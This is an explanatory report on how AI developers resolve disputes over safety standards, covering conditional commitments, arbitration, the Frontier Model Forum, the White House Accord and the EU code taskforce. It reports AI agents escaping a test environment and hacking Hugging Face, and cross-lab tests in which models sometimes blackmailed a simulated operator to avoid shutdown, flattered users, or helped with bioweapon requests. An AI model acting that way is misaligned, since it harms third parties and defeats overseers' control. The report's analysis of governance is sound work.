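# Resolving disputes between AI developers over safety standards: peer forums and binding arbitration

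## Disputes over AI safety standards and the ways to settle them

AI developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), are companies that train and release their own advanced AI models. Since 2023 many of them have published their own safety standards, which set out how they will test a model, protect it against theft and misuse, and decide whether to release it. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) traces the practice from three early adopters (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) to the 16 companies that promised such standards at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and to 17 Chinese developers that made similar voluntary commitments. Industry bodies and governments have also set standards.

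AI developers have no agreed way to settle disputes over safety standards. These disputes concern four questions: what a standard means, whether a developer has met it, whether two developers' different methods protect equally well, and who pays when one firm's failure harms another. Other industries have handled similar disputes in two broad ways. Some use a peer forum, a standing meeting where members question one another's conduct but cannot issue a binding ruling. Others use binding arbitration, in which the parties agree in advance to obey the decision of private arbitrators.

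### What a standard means, and whether a rival has met it

AI safety standards often depend on words that careful readers can interpret differently. Pistillo gives the example of OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, in which one trigger for extra safeguards was "meaningfully improved assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is more exact. It specifies help to "novice" actors in creating known biological or chemical threats, measured against the tools available in 2021. But the help must still be "meaningful", so readers can still disagree about how much is enough.

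A sharper dispute over meaning concerns Anthropic's promise to pause. Under the company's earlier policy, as Williams and Freund describe it in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. When Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, readers argued over whether the promise had ever been unconditional. A member of Anthropic's staff wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not hold to similar ones, but conceded that people could easily have thought otherwise and that Anthropic was responsible for that. In the comments, a reader went back to an earlier text about such commitments and found it odd to read a promise to delay "if needed" as having an unstated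 exception for when rivals press ahead.

The text gives some support to both readings, and nobody had the authority to choose between them. In practice, the developer that wrote the standard interprets it and can rewrite it. Anthropic revised its standard again in April 2026, rewording two passages after readers pointed out that they could be clearer. Such revisions are a sensible way to improve a document, but they do little to help a competitor that had planned around the old wording.

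Clear public examples of the second kind, in which one AI developer formally accuses another of breaching a safety standard, are hard to find. The nearest case concerns contract terms. In August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI and had bought the coding tool Cursor, that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, saying it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI proposed a cutoff of 12 November, extended it, and on 2 December announced a new agreement with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI needed no ruling that SpaceX had broken a term or was about to, because it could withhold something SpaceX wanted. A developer that suspects a rival of skimping on safety tests usually has nothing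 comparable to withhold.

A developer that disputes a competitor's safety claims has less evidence than the competitor. Pistillo cites British government advice that developers should define thresholds through specific, testable observations, so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. But competitors do not have the same information. Anthropic, for instance, publishes regular reports on the risks of its models but understandably redacts sensitive details, so a rival that doubts a report must argue from the redacted version.

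### Whether two methods are equivalent

The third kind of dispute arises because developers measure danger on different scales. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI sets its "Critical" level at a model that either works as a superhuman research scientist or, for several months, produces generational improvements in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

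OpenAI's speed test is a fivefold acceleration over the pace of progress in 2024, while Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the average pace since 2018. If progress in 2024 was faster than that average, the gap is wider than the difference between fivefold and twofold. A model that tripled the pace would cross Anthropic's threshold but could still fall short of OpenAI's speed test. At its Critical level, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and its lower High level already requires security controls. Anthropic's plan at its threshold includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development work, systematic checks of its models' behaviour and published findings that at least one outside expert reviews. It is not obvious which package is stricter, since someone who cares most about a firm stop will prefer OpenAI's and someone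 who cares most about early action may well prefer Anthropic's.

Pistillo argues that such disparities make it hard to compare companies' policies. He proposes a shared list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills that a model must have before it can do something dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could seek a first consensus on the list, and official standards organisations could then complete it. This would narrow disputes over equivalence because developers would be testing for the same things, though they could still disagree about the results.

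### Conditional commitments

Some safety promises are conditional commitments, which a developer may relax if a competitor fails to take comparable precautions. These commitments make it more important to determine whether developers' precautions are equivalent than it would be if each developer kept its promises regardless of the others.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement of the April 2025 version, has a plain example. If another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It attached four conditions:

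- it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed;
- it would publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- it would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- it would still keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

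Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It has instead adopted "competitor-contingent commitments", which aim to keep it in line with the recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI's requirement, by contrast, stands until a rival falls short. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (2026), effective from 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

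Anthropic makes a serious argument for conditional promises to pause. It reasons that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An unconditional promise might therefore leave the world less safe, and a company that foresaw this might never make one.

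The problem is that OpenAI itself decides whether the condition holds, and it would save time and money by finding a competitor's safeguards inadequate. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. These people must also judge a system they did not build, largely from what its maker chooses to publish, so they could be wrong even if they judge honestly.

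One developer's error could also lead another to weaken its safeguards. Suppose developer A wrongly concludes that B's safeguards are not comparable, and loosens its own. B sees this and invokes its own clause to do the same. Each has kept its word as it understands it, but overall protection has dropped. If OpenAI's fourth condition means staying more protective than the rival, it seems to limit this problem when both companies measure protection on the same scale, because they cannot both be more protective than each other. If each uses its own scale, both can sincerely claim to be more protective.

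In explaining why its recommendations rest on arguments for safety rather than fixed tests, Anthropic warns that one actor's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate. It suggests that auditors or standards organisations might do this by voluntary means in the shorter run, but this proposal does not yet create a neutral judge.

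### When one firm's failure harms another: OpenAI and Hugging Face

A large, recent example of the fourth kind of dispute comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safety restrictions. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

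Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and he did not ask for damages. According to *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026), he publicly asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for researchers to build better defences. By late July OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request. Delangue then told CNN that the two companies were having "good talks", according to the Russian-language article *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). He added that Hugging Face, a firm of about 200 people, had neither the resources nor the wish to fight long court cases against the largest AI developers, although he thought existing law should hold companies responsible for such errors.

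As far as is publicly known, the talks between OpenAI and Hugging Face had produced no settlement by early December, and Hugging Face had not sued. The companies may have reached a private understanding. Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI por dejar que sus agentes de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI tried to invest $100 million in Hugging Face after the attack and that the negotiation failed. It is the only source for this claim, and an investment would have differed from the donation of computing power that Delangue wanted. In September the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. The purchase was still pending in mid-November, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026).

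The facts were examined more fully than the question of payment. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and on the same day two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The analysis is much better evidence than a company's word alone, but OpenAI chose the period, and a tribunal would have let Hugging Face argue for a wider one. Fault also remained in dispute. Jacobs reports that some security researchers blamed a misconfigured test environment, which would make the episode more an ordinary human error than a new type of attack.

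A third party, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September, according to Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). LASST asked for an injunction barring OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access to other people's computers. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit. The company cannot escape liability just by arguing that the AI acted on its own, because a 2025 California law rules out that defence. LASST's founder said he acted after Hugging Face had indicated it would not sue, because it was important that "somebody do it" (quoted in California Political Review, *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law*, 2026). A judge may therefore rule on OpenAI's conduct without deciding what, if anything, it owes Hugging Face for the harm.

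### Procedures in order of force

Companies in a dispute over AI safety standards can choose among several procedures, which differ mainly in who decides and what a party risks by ignoring the result.

| Procedure | Who decides | What follows if a party ignores the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Peer forum | Nobody; members question and persuade | Embarrassment, and less cooperation from peers |
| Mediation | The parties, with a neutral person's help | A claim for breach of contract, if they signed a settlement |
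| Expert determination | A specialist whom the parties appoint | A claim for breach of contract |
| Arbitration | One or more arbitrators, under rules the parties accepted | A court enforces the decision |
| Court | A judge, whether or not the defendant agrees | The state enforces the judgment |

A peer forum costs little and can discuss a concern before anyone is harmed, but it only reaches those who join. The day after Delangue published his requests, Nvidia announced an alliance of companies for AI security that included Hugging Face but not OpenAI.

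Mediation brings in a neutral person who helps the parties negotiate but cannot impose an answer. JAMS's *AI-on-AI Incidents* uses the Hugging Face breach to argue for mediation, though JAMS sells mediation and arbitration services and so has an interest in the conclusion. Litigation works best when the chain of causes is reasonably clear, when the party that knows most must give a full account, and when money largely repairs the harm. In a breach like this one, only a few engineers on each side may understand the causes, and damages do nothing to prevent the next incident. In mediation, neutral experts could lead joint technical sessions and produce an account that both sides trust. The parties could then sign commitments on testing, on notifying each other, and on giving legitimate defenders access to capable AI tools during an attack. Hugging Face had needed such access. Jacobs reports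 that commercial AI tools refused to process the attack code, and the company had to turn to an open model that it ran on its own systems.

JAMS concedes that mediation cannot replace forensic investigation, mandatory reports to regulators or the rights of people who did not take part. Other developers would also have learned little about what careful testing requires from a private settlement between OpenAI and Hugging Face, unless the parties published it. In mediation, the weaker side also has to bargain without a decision to rely on.

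Expert determination suits narrow technical questions, such as whether a model scored above 80% on a particular test. The parties agree by contract to accept a specialist's answer. The process is quick, and courts in many countries will interfere only for reasons such as fraud or a departure from the expert's instructions. But it works only if an expert can answer the question. For example, an expert can't decide whether two sets of safeguards are comparable until someone defines "comparable".

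Courts have the most force. A defendant cannot opt out, a judge can order it to hand over documents, and the judgment is normally public. The cost and the years involved put Delangue off. But courts still serve as a backstop, a stronger authority that can take disputes the gentler procedures leave unresolved. A regulator can also fill this role, and perhaps the standards authority now planned for frontier AI could too.

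### How arbitration works

Arbitration requires the parties' consent, which they usually give in a contract clause that sends future disputes to arbitration and defines which disputes it covers. They can also sign an agreement to arbitrate after a dispute has begun, but by then one side often sees an advantage in refusing. A safety policy that an AI developer publishes by itself is not ordinarily a contract with its competitors, and the White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. A rival that thinks a developer has broken such a promise therefore has no arbitration clause to invoke. JAMS points out that AI agents can also enter the systems of an organisation with which their operator has no contract. For arbitration to cover such events, developers would have to sign a common agreement beforehand.

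The parties then choose who decides. They may agree on one arbitrator, or each may name one, with the two nominees or an arbitration institution selecting a third to preside. In an AI dispute they could pick a lawyer to chair and an engineer who understands model testing, a choice litigants don't have in court. The pool of candidates may be small, however, because many people with the right knowledge have worked for one of the developers or hope to, and arbitrators must disclose ties that could cast doubt on their independence.

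The clause should also name a seat, the place whose law governs the arbitration's procedure. The hearings can happen elsewhere or online. The seat's courts can appoint an arbitrator if the parties can't agree on one, and they can cancel a decision that came out of a seriously unfair process. A Chinese and an American developer would probably argue hard over the seat and might settle on a third country.

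Arbitration hearings are private, but the duty to keep them confidential varies by country. English law generally implies one, while in the United States the parties should put it in their agreement to be sure of one. Privacy would let a developer show the arbitrators its security arrangements without revealing them to potential thieves. It would also keep the rest of the industry from learning how the arbitrators interpreted the standard, which is a loss when the dispute is about what the standard means. The parties can reduce that loss by agreeing to publish a redacted decision.

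The arbitrators' final decision is called an award. In most legal systems, a court will not reconsider whether the arbitrators got the facts or the law right. Awards of money are the easiest to carry out. An order to change how a company tests its models is harder, because someone must check compliance for months or years and the arbitrators' authority normally ends with the final award.

If the loser does not comply, the winner asks a court to enforce the award, and across borders it relies on the New York Convention. This 1958 treaty, in full the Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards, has more than 170 member states, among them the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France. Under Article II, courts must send parties to arbitration when they have a valid written agreement to arbitrate the matter. Under Article III, courts must recognise and enforce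 awards made in other countries. Article V lists the permitted grounds for refusal, which include:

- an invalid arbitration agreement;
- a party that had no proper notice or no chance to present its case;
- a decision on matters outside the agreement;
- arbitrators whose appointment did not follow the agreement;
- an award that a court at the seat has set aside;
- a subject that local law does not allow arbitrators to decide;
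- a conflict with the public policy of the country where the winner seeks enforcement.

A court might refuse on public policy grounds to enforce an award that required an AI developer to hand over dangerous technical information. If the dispute were between two Californian developers and the award were made in California, enforcement in the United States would normally rest on the Federal Arbitration Act. The Convention would become important if the winner pursued assets abroad.

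### Standing

Standing is the right to bring a claim before a given tribunal. The party that wants to sue is not always the victim. In the Hugging Face case, LASST wanted to sue over an intrusion that Hugging Face had suffered but did not want to sue over itself. LASST had suffered no intrusion that it knew of. It bases its right to sue on California's unfair competition law and argues that it had to divert staff and resources to respond to the incident. In arbitration, standing generally comes from the agreement, so outsiders like LASST would have none. Internationally the barrier is higher, because many tribunals accept only states as parties. Article 34 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice limits its cases to states, and only member governments can bring disputes at the World Trade Organization. If governments wrote AI safety standards into a treaty and gave disputes to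 a body of this type, an AI developer, as a company, could not file a complaint against a foreign rival it believed was breaking the rules. It would have to persuade its own government to take up the complaint as the state's own, which lawyers call espousal, or find another way to have it heard.

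## How AI developers discuss safety disagreements among themselves

An AI developer can raise a safety concern with a rival directly, without legal standing or its government's help. By early December 2026, the large developers could do so through an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, an exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, an accord six companies signed at the White House, and a taskforce for companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice. None of these can lead to a binding ruling on whether a company has kept a safety promise.

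### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists the same six members.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page describes a nonprofit that does not lobby and is funded by its members' fees. Executive director Chris Meserole leads it, and an operating board of representatives from the member companies oversees him. This structure suits technical cooperation but would be awkward for judging complaints, because the accused company would have a representative on the board and the other board members would all work for its competitors.

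Only companies at or near the front of the field can join. The Forum looks for firms that can develop or deploy "frontier" models at scale, which it defines as general-purpose models that outperform every model in wide use for at least 12 months. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* criteria, as they stood in 2024, also require a company to:

- publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models;
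- show that it reviews safety throughout a model's life, and that a review may delay or suspend a release;
- support outside evaluations and independent research;
- take part in the Forum's work and help to pay for it for at least three years.

A company that abandoned its safety reviews would no longer meet these conditions. But the Forum has not published any procedure for rechecking members after they join, or for expelling those that no longer qualify.

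Members share information under an agreement that they all signed in March 2025, after their experts and lawyers had spent about a year on its scope and legal protections. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary. It covers three categories:

- weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model past its safeguards);
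- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

All three categories concern technical facts about models and attackers. None covers whether a company ran the tests it had promised or released a model before its safeguards were ready. A member could share everything the categories describe and still keep quiet about a breach of its own safety policy.

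The agreement also restricts how members may use the information they receive. The Forum's 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, which include improving threat detection, designing evaluations and fixing weaknesses in a company's own systems. Complaining about another member is not on the list. If Microsoft learned through the Forum that people could easily bypass Meta's safeguards against biological misuse, it could check its own models for the same weakness. But nothing on the published list would clearly allow Microsoft to use the information to argue to a regulator or an arbitrator that Meta had broken a safety standard.

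The Frontier Model Forum argues that information sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It warns that companies will "rationally limit what they share" if joining a forum exposes them to reporting requirements. They would presumably share even less if they expected rivals to use their disclosures as evidence.

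The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous purposes. It planned to try voluntary sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. These are the Forum's own claims, which outsiders can't easily check because the exchanges depend on confidentiality.

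The Frontier Model Forum's public documents contain no procedure for complaints or disputes between members. As far as the public can tell, members who disagree about a safety standard can discuss it and then continue without resolving it. The Forum's mission page, membership criteria, announcements and 2026 brief do not identify anyone who would hear a complaint or any penalty for a member that breaks a commitment, and neither does its *FMF Information Sharing* page, which summarises the agreement. The agreement or the Forum's bylaws may contain more, but the Forum does not appear to have published either in full.

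The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed another limit. OpenAI belongs to the Forum, but even if it alerted its fellow members early, which is not publicly known, Hugging Face was not one of them. Hugging Face would probably struggle to qualify for membership, because its main business is hosting models that others have built.

### The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct form of peer review, in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies published their findings on 27 August.

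Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside the model, because these would have interfered with the tests. A typical safeguard of this kind is a filter that blocks dangerous requests before the model answers them. The results therefore describe how the models themselves behaved in artificial situations, and an ordinary customer would have had more protection.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, and slightly better at this than its own o3. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but gave more false answers.

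Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models overall, or better. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated with simulated users who wanted help with bioweapons, drug synthesis or terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily. When Anthropic gave the models a strong incentive and a clear opportunity, all of them, including its own, at least sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being shut down.

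Each company reported ways in which its rival's models did better than its own. That counts in favour of peer review, since a firm that only wanted to embarrass a competitor would have left those results out. Two developers could also agree on a measurement, such as the 70% refusal rate, and still disagree about safety. A developer that worries most about false information will see a high refusal rate as sensible caution, while one that wants its model to be useful will see it as a defect. OpenAI acknowledged both that the Claude models seemed to recognise their own uncertainty and that refusing so often made them less useful.

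Neither company seems to have publicly contested the other's results. OpenAI responded that GPT-5, which it had released earlier that August, flattered users less, gave fewer false answers and was more resistant to misuse. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, told the news site TechCrunch that he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude. But Anthropic had recently cut off a different OpenAI team, which it accused of breaking its terms of service. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the cutoff was unrelated to the safety testing. Still, a company that tests a rival's models does so on terms that the rival can change.

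Neither company appears to have published a second round by early December 2026, and no rule required one. The exercise also didn't examine whether each developer had followed its own safety policy, which is the hardest question in a dispute over standards. A company can test from the outside how a rival's model responds to a dangerous request, but it would need internal records and interviews with staff to find out whether the rival rushed its pre-release tests.

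In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Developers would probably accept this more easily than visits from a competitor's engineers, who might see commercial secrets. If the evaluators can publish their findings, they could also give rival developers the evidence they usually lack.

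### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

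Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives the wording of the Accord's four layers of control. In summary, each company should have:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems;
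3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal and external reviewers.

The signatories write that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. A writer who negotiated agreements for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, criticises this wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The writer says government lawyers would strike "believe" and "should" from one of the committee's agreements, because nobody could prove a breach of them, and ask for "will" or "shall" instead. In the Accord, the companies use "will" for just one promise, to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" on safety.

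The text is a little firmer than this criticism suggests. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* also quotes the signatories as writing, of the controls and audits, that their companies "are committed to doing this". If Anthropic accused Meta of ignoring the third layer, it could point to that line. But Meta could reply that the Accord set no date for hiring an auditor and no test of the auditor's independence, and nobody would have the authority to settle the dispute.

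The Accord states no consequences for companies that don't comply, according to The Standard's *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards*. Trump called it "morally binding". It also doesn't assign a federal agency to supervise compliance, create a certification process, name any auditors or set technical standards for them to apply (National Law Review, *Trump’s AI Accord*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI audits and could profit from stricter rules for auditors, but the question is fair because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

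The promise to meet regularly could be the most useful part, because it brings the signatories together to discuss standards. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that it may reassure companies that they can cooperate on safety without breaking competition law, when a lawsuit already accuses four of them of colluding to slow down. But in the published text, the companies promise only to establish standards and best practices, not to review whether a signatory has met them. The one-page text also leaves open how they would settle a disagreement about what the standards should be.

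#### The December deadlines

On 3 December 2026 members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on some dates. CNA (2026) summarises the White House's statement about the meeting:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor models and stop them from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
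| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

This improves on the September text. Anyone can ask on 1 January whether Google has hired an auditor, and the answer should be yes or no. The board review is a weaker commitment, because a company whose committee met in March could say it had aimed for January and missed.

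Oddly, companies must hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will examine. An auditor could help a company write those standards, but would then be partly assessing its own work. The phrase "minimum internal standards" also leaves some doubt about whether the six companies will share one minimum or each write their own. If each writes its own, all six could comply while protecting the public to very different degrees, and the Accord would give them no way to decide whose standards were adequate.

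A company that breaks its word under the Accord could still face legal action, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can act against companies that deceive the public. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. He is also a vice chair of the task force. If a signatory falsely announced in January that an independent auditor was monitoring its models, the FTC might have a case. Its case would be much weaker if the company had said only that it believed it should have an auditor. The December promises may therefore have more legal weight than the Accord, though both are voluntary.

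The task force's role could also make companies less willing to talk. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it will not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". The task force is also considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. A company's lawyers would have good reason to vet what its engineers planned to say in front of it.

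Some developers are also talking to each other without the government. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in mid-September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. The three companies plan to create their own standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

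### The EU code's signatory taskforce

The European Union also has a forum for developers, but it operates alongside a regulator with real powers. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

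Companies that sign the code can join a Signatory Taskforce, which the European Commission's AI Office chairs. There they discuss how to apply the code and comment on the AI Office's guidance. If Google and Mistral, a French developer, read a passage of the safety chapter differently, they can raise it there. Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers, and the taskforce does not rule on whether a company has complied.

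The Commission has been able to use its full enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. Under Article 101 it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that leaves the taskforce or refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. By contrast, a company that stays out of the White House Accord has no duties under it.

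Article 89 of the Act also gives a "downstream provider", a firm that builds an AI system on someone else's model, a formal right to complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the rules. A start-up that built a medical assistant on an OpenAI model could use this right. Anthropic could not use it merely because it competes with OpenAI, though it could still write to the AI Office with its concerns.

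Because the regulator takes part in the taskforce, a company that admits there that it is struggling to meet the code is telling the body that can fine it. Developers may therefore raise questions about interpretation in the taskforce but save embarrassing problems for the Frontier Model Forum, where no regulator is present.

These groups' memberships only partly overlap. The table below covers the large American developers that the Forum and the Accord bring together. The code's signatories are those on record in August 2025, when its first duties took effect.

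| Company | Frontier Model Forum | White House Accord | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in all three columns. Amazon and Nvidia have none of these groups in common. Chinese developers belong to none of them, although they compete directly with the companies listed. After the White House met the largest AI companies in August 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy about rules they could not see.

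Companies can also use a forum to take sides. The security alliance that Nvidia announced after the Hugging Face break-in has 36 other members, including Microsoft and SpaceX, who can share open models, data and defensive tools. It leaves out Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. The alliance also argues that governments should see open models as essential to security, which suits its members better than the three absent companies, whose leading models are closed.

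### The case for forums, and the cost of ignoring them

Peer forums are much faster than arbitration. When Anthropic published several jailbreaking weaknesses, the Frontier Model Forum helped notify researchers at other companies, who could then check their own models. An arbitration would normally take months, so a ruling on whether a model met a standard might well arrive after the developer had replaced that model. Even the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models were partly out of date by the time they were published, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 in the meantime.

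Forums also let engineers speak frankly. A company can describe a failed safeguard in a forum without admitting legal fault, but the same description in an arbitration could make it lose the case, so its lawyers would probably tell the engineers to say as little as possible. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, argues that policy should aim above all for fast disclosure and joint repair. He says the worst outcome would be for companies to "hide the vulnerabilities" because they expected punishment for reporting them (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*).

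This argument is persuasive for problems that threaten every developer. If a new jailbreak works on several companies' models, each company benefits from hearing about it early, and the one that reports it can expect useful warnings in return. Nearly everything the Frontier Model Forum says its members have shared concerns problems like this.

Discussion in a peer forum is much less persuasive when one developer thinks another has broken a safety standard. The accused company has little to gain from candour and may have to delay a profitable release if it concedes the point. It can disagree, or promise to look into the matter and do nothing. No one in the forum can order it to hand over test results. Its rivals could complain publicly, but if they learned of the problem through confidential exchanges, they may have promised not to disclose it.

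A developer that ignores its peers does face some consequences. Other companies may share less with one that never shares anything, and journalists will ask awkward questions of a signatory of the Accord that has no auditor by January. However, these consequences depend on other people finding out and caring enough to act, and a developer that expects a new model to earn billions of dollars could easily decide to accept them.

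The other members may also be reluctant to press the point, because each of them might one day need the same leniency. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, so if one left, the rest would lose a valuable source of information and a share of the Forum's income.

Chris Parker, a colleague of Laseter's, suggests product recalls as a model for AI policy. Companies sometimes discover defects that customers and regulators cannot see, so a recall system needs companies to report them voluntarily, but regulators can step in when a company does not. The EU has a similar arrangement, with a taskforce for discussion and a Commission that can investigate and impose fines. The Frontier Model Forum relies only on voluntary cooperation, and a member that doubts another's safety claims cannot appeal to a stronger authority within it.

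## Nuclear plant operators reviewing one another

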